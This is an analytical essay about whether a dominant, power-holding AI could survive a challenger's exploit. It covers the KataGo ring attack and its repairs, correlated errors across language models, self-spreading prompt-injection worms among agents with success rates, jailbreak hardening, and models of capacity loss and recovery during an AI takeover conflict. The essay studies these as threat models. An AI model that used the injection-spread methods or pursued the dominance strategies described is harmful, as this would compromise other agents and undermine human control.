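A copy of the AI could survive on a disk in an abandoned mine without controlling anything. It needs a computer and electricity to do anything. To remain dominant, it also needs factories, weapons, and people or machines that carry out its orders, in enough places to stop its rivals from taking over.

Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) restates the lock-in argument with the example of a ruler who wants to preserve a constitution forever. The ruler builds an AI whose goal is to enforce it and gives the AI the means to do so, including military and police robots that obey the constitution. The ruler also stores copies of the AI's weights, the numbers that determine how its neural network behaves, in several places. The original AI is available to check that later versions keep to their goals. The copies protect the AI from being lost,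 but it would still need the robots to enforce the constitution.

A backup system can survive an attack and still stop working. The attacks of September 11, 2001 destroyed a data centre in New York, and a backup centre across the river took over as planned. Its equipment was intact, but chaos in the streets kept staff from reaching it, and Baker and colleagues recount that it eventually could no longer run unattended. A dominant AI might avoid this problem by using robots for maintenance, but the robots would also need power, spare parts and working communications.

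In the ten-site example, the protection redundancy gives depends on how many sites must survive. Suppose again that an attack has a 30% chance of disabling each site, and that the AI needs one surviving site to preserve a copy, three to rebuild, and seven to keep its rivals in check. The middle column of the table gives the chance that too few sites survive if failures are independent, and the last column adds the 5% chance of a flaw that disables all ten.

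| What the AI needs | Independent failures | With a possible shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 site, to preserve a copy | 0.0006% | 5.0% |
| 3 sites, to rebuild | 0.16% | 5.2% |
| 5 sites | 4.7% | 9.5% |
| 7 sites, to stay dominant | 35% | 38% |

The shared flaw adds little if the AI needs seven sites, because ordinary attacks are already dangerous. If it needs only one or three, the challenger's chance of winning comes almost entirely from the shared flaw. The choice of seven is arbitrary, and an AI with a hundred times the military strength of all its rivals might stay dominant with a single site. The closer its rivals are to matching it, the more sites it needs.

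With between three and six surviving sites, the AI in this example has lost its dominance but can still rebuild. The exploit has reached too few sites to be decisive. It still gives the challenger an opportunity, but one that is useful only if the challenger can seize the remaining sites before the AI recovers.

An AI with only one or two surviving sites can't rebuild on its own, but someone else might rebuild it. A person who had prospered under the AI could supply the missing computers, or a surviving copy could persuade someone to help. The challenger would therefore have to keep searching for copies long after it had taken over, and might need much of the surveillance that *AGI and Lock-in* predicts a dominant power would use against its challengers.

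## Do an AI's copies and backups share the same weaknesses?

Exact copies of an AI share its blind spots. Building some of the backups differently removes some of these shared weaknesses, but probably fewer than the owner would hope, because people who never worked together have repeatedly built systems that fail in the same places.

### The same blind spot in rival Go programs

Wang and colleagues trained their adversary only against KataGo, and it won over 97% of its games against that program. Without further training, it won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs.

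Human players found that the other programs share KataGo's blind spot, although these figures suggest that they mostly lack it. Pelrine beat Leela Zero even when it searched with 100,000 visits per move, and other people have used the ring attack against ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai.

The likely explanation is that the programs share the misjudgment but choose different moves when they are far ahead and many moves win about equally well. The adversary learned which of these moves KataGo tends to choose and built its traps around them. Leela Zero often chooses others, and one of them may spoil the trap by chance, even though the program has detected no danger. The adversary also makes mistakes after reaching a winning position, because KataGo rarely punished them in training. Human attackers usually close off every way out, so their version of the attack transfers better to other programs.

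A failed attack is weak evidence that a system lacks the flaw the attack targets. Suppose a dominant AI tested a backup design by replaying an attack that had worked on its main design, and the backup survived 19 times out of 20. The backup might still have the same flaw, and a more flexible attacker could exploit it.

Changing the type of neural network did not remove the flaw either. For *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng and colleagues built a Go program around a vision transformer, which processes the board quite differently from the networks in KataGo and its rivals. A newly trained adversary still beat it with a ring attack. The programs may share this flaw because they all learned from games in which such rings are rare.

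But two versions of one program can have different flaws. KataGo's developers publish networks saved at many stages of its training. Wang and colleagues' adversary did well against a version from about a quarter of the way through training, but not against a much earlier one. At another stage of its own training, the adversary had learned to beat that early version but did poorly against the later ones.

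### Language models that make the same mistakes

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, come from many companies but learn from overlapping collections of text. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. They would have agreed only a third of the time if each had picked at random from three wrong options.

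Models from the same company were more alike, but the larger and more accurate models made highly correlated errors even when their developers and architectures differed. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), by Shashwat Goel and colleagues, also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. This makes it harder for an AI to catch its errors by consulting several other very capable systems.

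Two models that give the same wrong answer to a quiz question aren't necessarily open to the same attack. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) reports more direct evidence from a public competition. Participants made 1.8 million attempts to trick 22 AI agents into breaking their rules, and more than 60,000 succeeded. Attacks that worked on one model often worked on others.

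### Attacks that spread between agents

A challenger might not have to attack each copy separately if the copies can infect one another. In *Agent Smith*, Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) simulated up to a million agents, all running LLaVA-1.5, a language model that can also interpret images. They put one manipulated image into the memory of one randomly chosen agent. In each round, the agents paired off at random and chatted, and infected agents could pass the image on. After 27 to 31 rounds, nearly all of the million agents were infected and giving harmful answers.

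The spread follows a simple equation. In each pair, one agent asks and the other answers, and only the asker can infect its partner. Let *c* be the fraction of agents that carry the infection, β the chance that an infected asker infects a healthy partner, and γ the chance that an infected agent recovers in a given round. Then

d*c*/d*t* = β*c*(1 − *c*)/2 − γ*c*

The first term represents new infections and the second represents recoveries. If β is greater than 2γ, the infection spreads until it reaches a fraction 1 − 2γ/β of the agents. Otherwise it dies out. For example, if β is 40% and γ is 10%, half of the agents end up infected. Raising γ to 20% would eventually end the outbreak.

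The attacker needs to compromise only one agent to start, however large the population, and the time needed to infect the rest grows only with the logarithm of the population. In the best case for the attacker, where β is 1 and no agent recovers, a thousandfold increase in population, such as from a million agents to a billion, adds only 2 × ln(1,000), or about 14 rounds. Extra copies are a strong defence when attacks on separate sites succeed or fail independently, but here they provide only a short delay.

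In 2024, Gu and colleagues knew of no practical defence that would keep the infection rate (β) at or below twice the recovery rate (γ). Their simulation also favoured the attacker, because any agent could be paired with any other and all ran the same model.

Two studies from 2026 use more realistic settings. In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) attacked OpenClaw agents on an isolated network. OpenClaw is an open-source program for personal AI agents with more than 40,000 active installations. They counted a trial as a success only if the infection survived a restart, carried out the attacker's instruction and passed itself on. Across five language models, 63% of 2,250 trials succeeded.

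The success rate depended on the model and the route of infection. The table shows the overall rate and the rates for two of the three routes tested.

| Language model | Message from another agent | Third-party add-on | All three routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 96% | 91% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 71% | 89% | 78% |
| GLM-5 | 39% | 90% | 56% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 39% | 87% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 31% | 53% | 40% |

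Running a mixture of these models would give an owner a good deal of protection against infected messages but much less against infected add-ons, which succeeded at least 87% of the time on four of the five models.

Zhang and colleagues also adapted the attack to Hermes Agent, which has separately written code and additional security features, and infected it at comparable rates. They attribute this to a design both programs share. The agents do not reliably distinguish their owner's instructions from text written by a stranger, and they can act on either.

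The infections spread through chains of up to five agents, the longest that the experiment allowed. Chains were shortest when each agent had to restate the message in its own words, because the instructions became vaguer at every step. Zhang and colleagues projected the spread through a population of 40,000 agents with five contacts each per cycle. Even with the most resistant model, about 95% would end up infected if owners cleaned 5% of infected agents per cycle, and 37% if they cleaned half. The projection assumes that contacts are evenly spread, so a network divided into isolated groups might have fewer infections.

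Running OpenClaw agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment with limited access to the rest of the computer, stopped the attack completely. But in the public configurations that Zhang and colleagues examined, no owner had turned on the controls that would have broken the cycle of infection. A dominant AI would presumably be more careful than the average OpenClaw user, although isolating its agents would make it harder for them to work together.

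Agents can infect one another without exchanging messages. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) simulated assistants that each had a private memory and worked only for their own user, but the users sent one another documents. The attack began in a single document. When an assistant read it, the attacker's goal could enter the assistant's memory and later reappear in documents it wrote. The goal spread to 38% of assistants running GPT-5.6 Luna, 47% with Kimi-K2.6, 85% with GPT-OSS-120B and 98% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. In larger simulations, which started with 30 assistants and three infected documents, it reached between 60% and 100% of the assistants.

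Within each simulation, every assistant used the same model, and the researchers tuned the attack to each model separately. The results therefore show how an attack can spread among identical systems, but reveal little about a mixed population. Finding a working attack also cost much more for stronger models. The search took 4,002 test runs for GPT-5.6 Luna, and the researchers gave up on Grok 4.6 after 571 because of the cost. The main version of the attack required the attacker to keep an outside server running, so a dominant AI could disable that version by blocking connections to unknown servers.

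A backup on a disk in a sealed vault has the same weakness as the running AI, though an attack that spreads through messages or files can't reach it there. It may be infected when someone restores it and lets it read the AI's files. *Share-Borne AI Virus* gives this as the reason resetting an assistant's memory would not end an outbreak. In one simulation, a single document kept infecting new readers for 41 time steps and led to 22 of the 30 infections.

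Defences against such slow attacks are also less developed. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, sorted 116 papers into 28 categories by which part of an agent an attack targets and how long it takes to act. Seven categories had no published defence. Chu names four of the seven, and all four involve attacks that build up across sessions or lie dormant.

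### A shared update and shared mathematics

Copies that never communicate can still depend on the same supplier. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed Windows computers running its software. Microsoft estimated that it affected 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of all Windows computers, but many belonged to airlines, banks and hospitals. The computers were in different countries and had different owners, and a spare was no help if it had received the same update.

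CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. But computers stuck in a crash could not download the correction, so technicians had to repair many of them by hand. Delta Air Lines was still cancelling flights days later. Macs and Linux machines kept working because the faulty file went only to Windows.

This was an accident, but an attacker could use the same channel. If a dominant AI could repair all its copies within minutes, a challenger who got a harmful update into the system could disable them all just as quickly. Sending each update to a few sites first would limit the damage, but it would also delay genuine repairs at the other sites.

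Distant sites may also share a dependence on cryptography. Paoletto mentions in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that it protects bank logins and private calls and can help secure a city's electrical grid. A dominant AI would probably also need it to keep its messages secret and let its copies recognise genuine orders.

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased AI models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, so they have existed for as long as the methods have. Two organisations could write all their own software and still share the flaw because they had chosen the same method.

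It is unclear how much damage an attacker could do with these findings. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, quote US security agencies saying the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". Officials have not named the affected methods. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, collects several unconfirmed outside guesses, most of which point to elliptic-curve cryptography, one of the two main methods that secure the web.

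Replacing a shared method takes time even when its users know about the problem. Anthropic and OpenAI are hurrying to move their systems to newer standards and expect to finish in the first half of 2027. The new standards, which were meant to withstand quantum computers, rest on different mathematics and do not have the newly found weaknesses.

Different mathematics can have its own flaws, though. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, although the result affects no system in production. If everyone moves to one new standard, they will again share any weakness it has.

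An AI could reduce this risk by signing every order with two unrelated methods. If its copies required both signatures to be valid, a forger would have to break both methods, but a fault that made the copies reject one kind of signature would block every order. If the copies accepted either signature, orders would still get through despite such a fault, but a forger would need to break only one method. The AI would therefore have to weigh the risk of forged orders against the risk of losing contact with its copies.

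### Does building systems separately help?

The standard argument for diversity is that people who work separately will make different mistakes. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). They gave 27 students at two universities the same specification for a simple missile-defence program, which had to decide whether to launch an interceptor. Each student wrote a version alone. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million test cases.

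Six of the programs never failed, and the average program failed about 700 times in a million. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on the same case about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, and in two cases eight programs failed together. Some students had made quite different errors, but the errors tended to affect the same difficult cases.

Diversity still helped. If an operator picked three of the programs at random and went by the majority, the group would fail only when at least two of them failed. Based on the published counts, this would happen about 37 times in a million, 19 times less often than a single program fails. If the programs failed independently, it would happen only about once in a million.

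This calculation assumes that test cases arrive at random, but a challenger would look for the worst ones. On either of the two cases that defeated eight programs, a random group of three would fail about 20% of the time, even though such groups look extremely reliable in ordinary use.

The 27 students had separate minds, but if a dominant AI designed all its backup systems itself, any mistake it consistently made could end up in every design. It could ask other AI systems to design some of the backups, but the evidence on correlated errors suggests that those systems might make many of the same mistakes.

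### Loyal copies or varied ones

A dominant AI that wanted to keep its goals for a very long time would have good reason to use identical copies. The resets that *AGI and Lock-in* proposes are simplest when there is only one trusted version. The AI could test that version thoroughly and treat any copy that behaved differently as suspect, but every copy would share that version's flaws.

If the AI used several different designs, it would have to ensure that each was loyal, so the dominant AI would face an alignment problem of its own. Suppose each new design has a 3% chance of developing goals that conflict with the AI's. If those chances are independent, there is a 26% chance that at least one of ten designs is disloyal. The other nine might be able to contain it, but it could also help a challenger by revealing where the backups are.

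A dominant AI could use different chips, operating systems, power supplies and communication links at each site without making any copy less loyal, because those parts have no goals. This variety would protect it from something like the CrowdStrike failure, but not from a blind spot in the neural network that all the sites run.

The AI could also add simple checks too limited to have goals of their own. *Share-Borne AI Virus* tested an off-the-shelf classifier that examines each new memory and flags instructions that seem to come from someone other than the user. It caught every infected memory from the main attack. It also flagged 4 of 24 harmless memories that resembled instructions, which might be tolerable. However, the attack was not designed to evade the classifier, and a challenger who knew about the classifier would try to evade it.

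Old versions of the AI might also provide variety. An early version might have much the same goals as the current one but different flaws. For example, the finished adversary could not reliably beat an early KataGo network. But an early version would also be weaker, and a challenger who expected to meet it could prepare a separate attack.

The AI would probably be most reluctant to vary the network that holds its goals and the method its copies use to recognise orders. A challenger who found a flaw in either could threaten every site at once, including backups that were offline when the attack began.

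## Can the AI recover before its challenger follows up?

Even if an exploit disables every copy of a dominant AI, the challenger has to act before the AI recovers. The AI will also try to stop the same exploit from working again. Go programs and language models have gone through several rounds of attack and repair, in which developers usually blocked the known attack and attackers then usually found a similar one that still worked.

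### A target that won't hold still

In the 2023 discussion of the Go results, Gwern argued that a dominant AI would be much harder to study than KataGo was. The researchers found the ring attack through a long search against a fixed copy of KataGo. Adam Gleave recalled that after they had blocked the pass attack, they doubted that the next adversary would ever win and considered cancelling its training. They let it run because they had idle processors, and a few days later the adversary happened to find a strategy that worked.

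Gwern thought an aligned AI was more vulnerable to such a search. Its developers would want to test one version thoroughly and keep using it, so anyone with access could experiment on that version until something worked. Most old exploits would stop working on a misaligned AI that kept improving itself, and any copy the challenger obtained would soon be out of date.

Gwern also suspected that KataGo was too small to be robust. By one speculative estimate, image-recognition networks might need about 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to lose most weaknesses of this kind. Programs like KataGo have around 100 million. If Go is about as hard as recognising images, these programs are a thousand times too small, and a dominant AI might have passed the necessary size long ago.

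Gleave and Euan McLean were less confident that growth would solve the problem. In their FAR.AI essay on vulnerable AI systems, they accepted that an AI might fix its weaknesses by improving itself, but thought even superintelligent systems might never become robust. Progress in machine learning helps attackers too. They would be surprised if an AI built in 2040 fell to an attack from 2020, but they found it very plausible that it would fall to one invented in between. They and Gwern therefore agree that old exploits stop working, which leaves open whether a challenger could find a new one in time.

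Gleave and McLean's best example of defenders winning is cryptography. For most of history, codebreakers kept defeating new ciphers, but AES, a cipher the US government adopted in 2001, has withstood decades of study. The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 make this example less reassuring, although it is unclear whether they affect AES.

A very fast attack might not need a follow-up. In an essay, A. Nobody argues that if one AI destroyed another in a single total strike, perhaps within seconds, the target would have no time to adapt. People would probably mistake the result for a malfunction and waste time trying to rebuild the system. But the essay also concedes that a weaker AI can't reliably eliminate stronger ones. If some copies of the target survived, the winner would have to keep hunting for them while it gathered more power.

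A strike that lasts two seconds gives the AI no time to defend itself, but if the AI can repair the damage in two days, the challenger still has to take over within that time.

### The leak and the flooded hold

Recovery can involve several jobs that take different amounts of time. Suppose a weld splits on a cargo ship and the hold takes on water. The crew can repair that one flaw in an hour by closing the seam. If the shipyard used brittle steel throughout, other seams will keep splitting until somebody removes the whole class of flaws by replacing the steel. The crew must also restore lost capacity by pumping out the hold and replacing the machinery that the water ruined, and better steel won't speed up that work.

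After the CrowdStrike failure, withdrawing the faulty update was much quicker than restoring the crashed computers. The pass attack on KataGo was easier to deal with, because a rule against passing too early blocked every attack of that kind. No fix that simple has worked against attacks that use rings of stones.

A challenger who plans to strike once doesn't need the exploit to work again. The time the AI takes to restore its capacity matters most. But the effect of some exploits lasts only as long as the flaw does. If a software fault makes every copy reject its orders, and nothing else is damaged, the copies can return to work as soon as the AI repairs the fault.

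### KataGo after the ring attack

David Wu, KataGo's developer, began repairing the ring flaw in December 2022. He started 0.08% of KataGo's practice games from handwritten positions that resembled the attack. As online players found other kinds of ring, he added those, and the share grew to a few tenths of a percent. The original adversary, which had won 97% of its games, could no longer beat the retrained program.

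Tseng, McLean and colleagues (*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, 2024) then tested whether the repair would hold against an attacker that could adapt. They trained the old adversary further against the repaired KataGo, using 8% as much compute as the repair had taken, and the adversary's win rate rose from zero to 92%. They also found a "gift attack" that had nothing to do with rings. KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason, and a rule against repeating earlier positions then stops it from capturing one in return, which revives a group of the adversary's stones that had seemed dead.

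In February 2024, Wu added positions from the gift attack and one of the new ring attacks to KataGo's training. The May 2024 version lost to another adversary that built larger, more oblong rings.

Tseng and colleagues also tried a more thorough defence. In each of nine rounds, they trained KataGo against the newest adversary until it stopped improving, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. KataGo played 18% of its training games against an adversary, a far larger share than in Wu's repair. Their third defence replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer.

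The table shows how well newly trained adversaries did against each defence. KataGo is superhuman at 64 visits per move, while the vision transformer needs about 32,768 to match top human players.

| Defence | New attack | Defender's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu's repair, December 2023 | Gift attack | 512 | 91% |
| Wu's repair, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
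| Wu's repair, May 2024 | Large, oblong ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring around a very small group | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training | Elongated ring | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of training | Elongated ring | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring on a crowded board | 65,536 | 78% |

Every attack in the table except the gift attack captures a ring. To a human player, the rings differ only slightly and are equally easy to defend against. KataGo apparently learned to handle the rings it had seen without learning what they had in common. Each repair fixed particular flaws and made the attacks harder, but did not remove the whole class of flaws. None of the later ring attacks on KataGo with 4,096 visits or more came close to the original 97%.

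These results support Gwern's view that old exploits stop working. With at least a little search, each improved KataGo usually beat the adversaries from all earlier rounds. However, it had practised against those adversaries. Ordinary progress had not removed the flaw, since the original ring attack worked on the latest KataGo as well as on some much weaker versions.

A challenger's exploit might therefore survive several generations of self-improvement as long as nobody had used it. Once the AI had seen it, a slightly different version might still work, but the original probably wouldn't. This gives the challenger a reason to keep the exploit secret and makes testing it risky, because a trial on one remote site might confirm that it worked but also give the AI the example it needed to repair its other sites.

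### Cheap repairs and expensive searches

Tseng and colleagues conclude that attackers have the advantage in Go, because finding a new attack takes much less compute than training the defender. The gift attack took 6% as much, and the elongated ring attack took less than 5%.

But repairs took even less compute. Over the nine rounds, finding new attacks took 18 times as much compute as training KataGo to resist them. If the contest were a long exchange of attacks and repairs, a dominant AI would need far less compute per round than its challenger and would also have far more available. But a challenger hoping to win with one exploit would need only one successful search.

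That search might not take long. The elongated-ring adversary needed about 500 days of work by a single graphics processor to win more than 60% of its games against the KataGo with nine rounds of training, when KataGo searched with 256 visits. If the work could be divided perfectly, 500 processors would finish in a day. The same adversary hardly ever won when KataGo searched with 4,096 visits, so a dominant AI could gain some protection by thinking longer about important decisions.

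All the adversaries trained against frozen copies of KataGo and could look up how it would respond to any position. Gwern doubted that a challenger would have this access. A challenger might manage with less. A Go player on the original team learned to beat Leela Zero frequently after only a few games of trial and error, because he already knew the attack from KataGo. However, the only consequence of each failed attempt was a lost game.

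Tseng and colleagues suggest that a program could update itself while an adversary was still learning to beat it, though they did not test this. Such updates would bring a Go program closer to the moving target that Gwern had in mind. Gleave and McLean also thought that an AI might not need to be robust in advance if it could detect exploitation and learn from it as it happened. But they warned that if a system learns from its attackers, they can influence what it learns. For example, a challenger could stage harmless attacks on the AI's satellite links so that it learned to treat trouble there as a false alarm.

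### How quickly do language models get harder to break?

Language models resemble a dominant AI more closely than Go programs do, and attackers test them constantly. A jailbreak gets a model to do something its safeguards should prevent, and a universal jailbreak does so for a wide range of forbidden requests. Neither would defeat a dominant AI by itself, but the efforts to stop them give some idea of how quickly AI developers can get ahead of skilled attackers.

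The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested, but they are taking longer to find, at least for some models and types of request. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart. Experts needed 40 times as long to find jailbreaks for biological misuse in the newer one. The British government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, describes this as an increase from minutes to several hours.

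A search of several hours is still short for a challenger with months to prepare. If the next model increased the search time another 40-fold, seven hours would become 280, or seven working weeks for one expert. Fifty experts could do that work in a day. A few more such increases would make the search infeasible, but nobody knows whether the increases would continue.

Training a model against an attacker that also keeps learning, much like the nine rounds in Go, has produced large improvements. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) tested one such model with three standard methods of finding jailbreaks that each adapt to the model. Their success rates fell from between 45% and 62% on the original model to between 7% and 25% after the training. The defence was aimed mainly at readable prompts and worked best against the two methods that produce them, while the third method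 still succeeded about a quarter of the time.

*OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it* (Constantin, 2026) describes an AI hacker that OpenAI built to find flaws in its own models and considers too effective to release. OpenAI used it to harden GPT-5.6 against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads. A dominant AI could do the same on a far larger scale, attacking each new version of itself before deploying it.

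But hardening a model against one kind of attack may leave it open to another. In July 2026, the month of the GPT-Red report, Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune that AISI had broken the same model's safeguards.

Less than three weeks later, FAR.AI published estimates of the cost of jailbreaking four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), less than $300 was enough to break the safeguards of either Gemini 3.1 Pro or Grok 4.5, while those of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the tests. OpenAI may have strengthened its model in the meantime, or FAR.AI may have missed what AISI found. A dominant AI that tested its own repairs would also be unsure whether a repair had worked or its tests had missed the flaw.

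### Blocking the route

Some defences against prompt injection try to recognise malicious text. *AutoDojo* (2026) tests them by rewording an attack, without changing its meaning, until the defence lets it through. A developer could train the detector on the reworded attacks, but after each update an attacker could run AutoDojo again to look for wordings that the detector still misses.

The two defences that held up best in those tests, CaMeL and ROPE, restrict where an agent may get the information it uses in an action. For instance, an assistant that pays bills might be allowed to take account numbers only from its owner's address book. Nothing written in a stranger's email could then redirect a payment. But the assistant also couldn't pay a genuine supplier who had just emailed a new account number.

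A dominant AI could apply the same principle to its most dangerous actions. If its copies accepted shutdown orders only through one protected channel, a challenger could no longer shut them down with a clever message, but it could attack that channel instead. This kind of repair removes a class of flaws by making security depend on a smaller part of the system, which the AI would have to protect extremely well.

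It would also be hard to keep a challenger from exploiting a blind spot like KataGo's. The ring attack uses only legal moves, and KataGo has to respond to its opponent's stones. An AI in a conflict would likewise have to respond to its challenger's actions, even if it misjudged them.

### When the response costs more than the attack

An AI that discovers it has been exploited may not know how far the damage extends. Shutting down everything that might be affected is cautious, but it gives the challenger more time.

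Similarly, on June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To comply, Anthropic had to switch both off for all customers. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said the government apparently knew of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. The demonstration Anthropic reviewed had found only a few minor, already known software vulnerabilities. Testers had earlier spent thousands of hours on the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, though Anthropic suspects that no developer can currently achieve perfect resistance to jailbreaks.

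Access began to return on July 1 (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). The government decided when to lift the controls, so the nineteen days without access don't measure how quickly engineers can repair a flaw. But they suggest that an exploit can keep a system out of use for much longer than the exploit's direct damage would. Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout, and a dominant AI would presumably also have older or simpler systems to fall back on.

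### A hundred units against ten

How quickly the AI must recover depends on how far ahead it was. Suppose a dominant AI has 100 units of capacity, meaning everything it needs to fight and produce, and its challenger has 10. These numbers and the repair rates below are invented for illustration.

If the exploit only destroys capacity, the AI has to lose 90 of its 100 units to fall to the challenger's 10. If the challenger can capture capacity and use it, 45 units are enough to make the two sides equal, because each captured unit moves from the AI's total to the challenger's, leaving both with 55.

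Even an extraordinarily successful exploit that destroyed 80% of the AI's 100 units of capacity would leave the AI with 20, twice as many as the challenger. If the AI repaired 5 units a day, it would have 60 after eight days and 100 after sixteen.

At that rate, destroying even more gains the challenger little time. An AI that had lost 95% would need only a day to match the challenger again. But a constant repair rate assumes that the attack spares whatever does the repairs. If the surviving capacity has to rebuild the rest, recovery starts slowly. If capacity grows by 10% a day, for example, growing from *S* units to *C* units takes ln(*C*/*S*) / ln(1.1) days.

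| Capacity destroyed | Units left | Days to regain 10 units at 5 units a day | Days to regain 10 units at 10% growth a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5 | 1.0 | 7.3 |
| 99% | 1 | 1.8 | 24 |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 2.0 | 48 |

The challenger never has more than two days to follow up if the AI repairs itself at a constant rate, but if the AI's capacity grows back by 10% a day, each tenfold reduction in the capacity that survives gives the challenger another 24 days. A challenger might therefore do better to target the AI's spare parts, repair robots and machine tools than to destroy more of its weapons.

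The challenger also has to capture units fast enough to outpace the AI's repairs. In the earlier example of an 80% loss, with the AI repairing 5 units a day, the AI has a lead of 10 units if the challenger starts capturing units immediately. Repairs add 5 to that lead each day, and each captured unit reduces it by 2. If the challenger captures *r* units a day, it draws level after 10 / (2*r* − 5) days. This takes ten days at 3 units a day and two days at 5. If the challenger captures fewer than 2.5 units a day, the AI's lead grows until the repairs are complete.

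If the challenger's allies need four days to get ready, the AI's lead grows from 10 units to 30. Capturing 5 units a day, they then need six days instead of two to draw level. This calculation leaves out the AI's own attacks on the challenger, which it could begin with twice the challenger's strength.

The challenger may also lose the capacity it captures. Suppose the exploit lets it take control of 45 units of robots and data centres by sending them false orders. The two sides are then equal until the AI repairs the flaw and its machines start to reject those orders. If that happens on the second day, the AI could be back to 100 units without rebuilding anything. To prevent this, the challenger would have to use the first day to replace the machines' keys and software, or to put its own people in the buildings to stop anyone from resetting the machines.

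## Does a larger attack surface help the challenger or make each exploit count for less?

A challenger with only days to follow up has to hit the right target, and there are far more targets in the world than on a Go board. Extra flaws help the challenger only if some of them are in things the whole AI depends on, and if the challenger finds one of those before the AI does.

### More strategies than anyone can list

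A Go player can only place a stone or pass. *Real is rich*, an article from Arbital, a former website about AI alignment and mathematics, lists ways to win a real game of chess besides making legal moves. A player could bribe the referees, drug the opponent, switch pieces when the opponent isn't looking, or sabotage the cameras so that the opponent seems to have cheated.

Arbital calls a domain "rich" relative to a mind if the domain contains too many irregular strategies for that mind to search and the known rules don't allow the mind to prove that some outcome is impossible. The real world is rich for everyone, but tic-tac-toe isn't rich for an adult, who can draw against any opponent after learning a few rules.

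This supports the hopeful view, because an AI defending itself in a rich domain can't list every way someone might attack it. It could check every line of its software and still overlook a maintenance worker at its main chip factory who would let the challenger in.

The argument was originally a warning that people couldn't predict what a very intelligent AI would do. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* gives the example of showing a sketch of an air conditioner to someone from the eleventh century. They might understand cooling a house with river water, but they wouldn't recognise the sketch as a solution because they wouldn't know the physics behind it. *Real is rich* works from the assumption that any superintelligence has at least a one-in-three chance of being beyond our ability to anticipate, unless its options are extremely narrow.

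In a conflict between two AIs, this argument favours whichever understands more of the domain. That would often be the dominant AI, because it has more computers and laboratories. A later challenger might be more intelligent, but a large attack surface doesn't make it more intelligent.

The Arbital article does mention that an agent that is less competent overall can still be unpredictable if it searches a part of the domain that its opponent handles badly. The program that beat KataGo did this with rings of stones. But a rich domain also hides the AI's options from the challenger. Even if the challenger finds the one decisive strategy it needs, the AI might discover the plan through a single method the challenger didn't expect.

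### Chess without a queen

The essay *When do brains beat brawn in chess?* tests how far skill can make up for missing resources. Its author, an amateur with a chess rating of about 1100, played against Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, in games where Stockfish started with fewer pieces. When Stockfish played without a rook, the author needed about 20 games to get a draw and another 30 to win. Without its queen, Stockfish could no longer reliably beat the author.

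Several commenters on the essay objected that Stockfish is bad at this kind of game. It assumes its opponent will find the best reply to every move, so it doesn't set traps that only a weak player would fall into. Another program, LeelaQueenOdds, trained to play without its queen against a model of strong human players and learned to exploit their mistakes.

One commenter quotes the grandmaster Larry Kaufman's March 2025 estimates of how strong a person must be to break even against programs of this kind. In games with five minutes per player and three extra seconds per move, the person would need a rating on Lichess, an online chess site, of 2550 if the program starts without its queen, 3050 without a rook and 3200 without a knight. Magnus Carlsen, the top player, had a rating of 3131, so even he would probably lose a match against a program that starts without a knight.

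Given these results, a challenger that knows its opponent's habits well might achieve far more than its share of the world's factories would suggest. But in these games the side with fewer pieces is much the better player. A challenger with fewer resources and less intelligence would be more like the amateur playing without a queen. It would also need a good model of the dominant AI's mistakes, whereas the chess program could learn from a model of human play.

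Another commenter doubts that we can learn much about real conflicts from chess, because real outcomes usually change more smoothly. In chess, moving a piece to the wrong square can turn a win into a loss. Outside games, most good actions have many similar alternatives that work almost as well, and only plans with a large margin for error are practical. Resources increase that margin because they let an actor control events more precisely. For example, the commenter suggests that controlling the whole planet's weather might take fewer resources than predicting it a year ahead.

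If that is right, even a clever plan that depends on forty precise steps will probably go wrong somewhere, and the challenger's small successes will usually have only small effects. Destroying 41 of an AI's 200 fuel depots would be little better than destroying 40. A single exploit could be worth the most in the exceptions, where effects are abrupt. For example, a digital signature is either valid or not, and interdependent power and communication networks can collapse suddenly after a little more damage.

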